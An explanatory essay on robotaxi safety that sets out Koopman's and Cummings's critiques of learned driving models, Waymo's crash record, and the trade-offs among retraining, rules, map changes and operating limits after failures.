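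He also warns that retraining may not work even for a known problem. His example is the Austin school district's attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to correct, though he calls this speculation. Waymo traced at least some of its school-bus violations to the order of two instructions, which weakens the example.

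Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. He adds that any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. That second claim is too broad, because it would classify Uber's one-second braking delay as a training problem even though engineers had written the delay into the software.

Koopman's criticism of safety engineering does not depend on that definition. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he writes that a traditional safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, applies to "a given operating environment". Public roads keep changing, and nobody can list everything on them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he adds that every software update could invalidate the experience gathered with earlier versions. This is his best reply to Waymo's crash record,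 although routine updates are unlikely to repeatedly erase such a large advantage. An update is more likely to create a new rare failure that takes months to show up in the crash totals.

Koopman considers remote human assistance the practical remedy, and he thinks current robotaxis are unworkable without it except under very restricted conditions. Remote assistance works only if the car requests help when it needs it, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and control to act, and the answer is right. The first condition is especially hard to meet because learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The last condition failed in Austin in January 2026, when an assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus.

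### Cummings: unpredictable models and ordinary bugs

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, is more sceptical of learned models. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that neural networks lack judgement when the world does not match their training data. She also argues that automation moves human error from driving to coding, citing the Pony.ai and TuSimple crashes, which more training data would not have prevented.

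Cummings's main statistical evidence comes from more than 200 crashes in California involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox vehicles between December 2021 and November 2023. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that the vehicle failed to detect an object in only 10 percent of the crashes, while in about half it detected something that was not there. Nearly half were rear-end collisions, about twice the share among human drivers. Cummings concludes that phantom braking is a major problem.

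A high share of rear-end collisions does not necessarily mean a high rate. If a car seldom hits anything, most of its crashes will be ones in which others hit it. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. That rate is better evidence about Waymo than the share is, but it does not rule out a problem at Cruise or Zoox, which had three to four times Waymo's crash rate in Cummings's data.

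Cummings objects most firmly to generative AI. In her slides for *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (2025), she writes "never in safety-critical systems", and *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* extends the objection to any influence over such a system. Waymo's use of a vision-language model conflicts with this broader rule even though the model only advises the driver.

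Missy Cummings argues that neural networks are unpredictable by design. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she notes that a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. That variation comes largely from random sampling, which engineers can turn off. But even without it, a small change in the light or the angle of a truck can produce a very different output from a network.

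Waymo's engineers accept part of this criticism. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot simply start again after a mistake. The remaining disagreement is about whether validation layers, simulation and remote staff catch enough of those mistakes. Koopman and Cummings want stronger outside checks. James (2026) reports in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* that Koopman argued in June that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance.

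### Retraining, rules, maps and operating limits

After a failure, a company can retrain the model, write a new rule, change the map or restrict where the car drives. The flooded road in San Antonio shows how these responses differ. Waymo's car detected the water and slowed, but still drove in.

| Remedy | How it could prevent another flood accident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Teach the model to judge depth and stop | May fail on unfamiliar floods or change behaviour elsewhere |
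| New rule | Stop for any water that might be too deep | Causes needless stops, and may conflict with other rules |
| Map change | Keep cars off roads that often flood | Misses floods in new places |
| Operating limit | Suspend service when heavy rain threatens | Stops many trips that would have been safe |

Retraining is the only one of the four that can improve how the model handles water in general. It is also the hardest to check, because it can change any of the network's weights, so engineers have to retest ordinary driving as well as floods. A new rule changes less, but it can start causing problems after a later change elsewhere in the software, as happened with Waymo's school-bus instructions.

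The choice between retraining and a rule also affects how widely a fix applies. According to Cummings, a model in the Cruise car that hit an articulated bus had estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus, and it rejected correct lidar data on the bus's location. Training on articulated buses would fix the estimate for those buses. A rule against driving into any space where lidar indicates a solid object would also protect against hitting other oddly shaped vehicles, but the car would brake more often for steam and spray.

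Map changes work best for things that stay in place, such as a utility pole or a dip in the road. Their effect also depends on how the software uses the map. Waymo treats its maps as an input to the model alongside the sensors, so marking a road as prone to flooding gives less assurance than excluding it from route planning.

Companies can impose operating limits before they know the cause of a failure, so limits are the fastest remedy. Waymo introduced weather restrictions on the day of the San Antonio accident, and in May 2026 it restricted freeway driving the day after seven of its cars had entered closed lanes. The limits also reduce service. According to the podcast Smart Driving Cars, Waymo paused in four cities after heavy rain and flooding.

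Limits also need a trigger that doesn't depend on the faulty component. A weather forecast can keep cars off the road even if their cameras misjudge water, but it can't warn of an overturned trailer. For that, the car has to detect when its perception is uncertain and stop or call for help. Calling for help can fail across a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff to respond.
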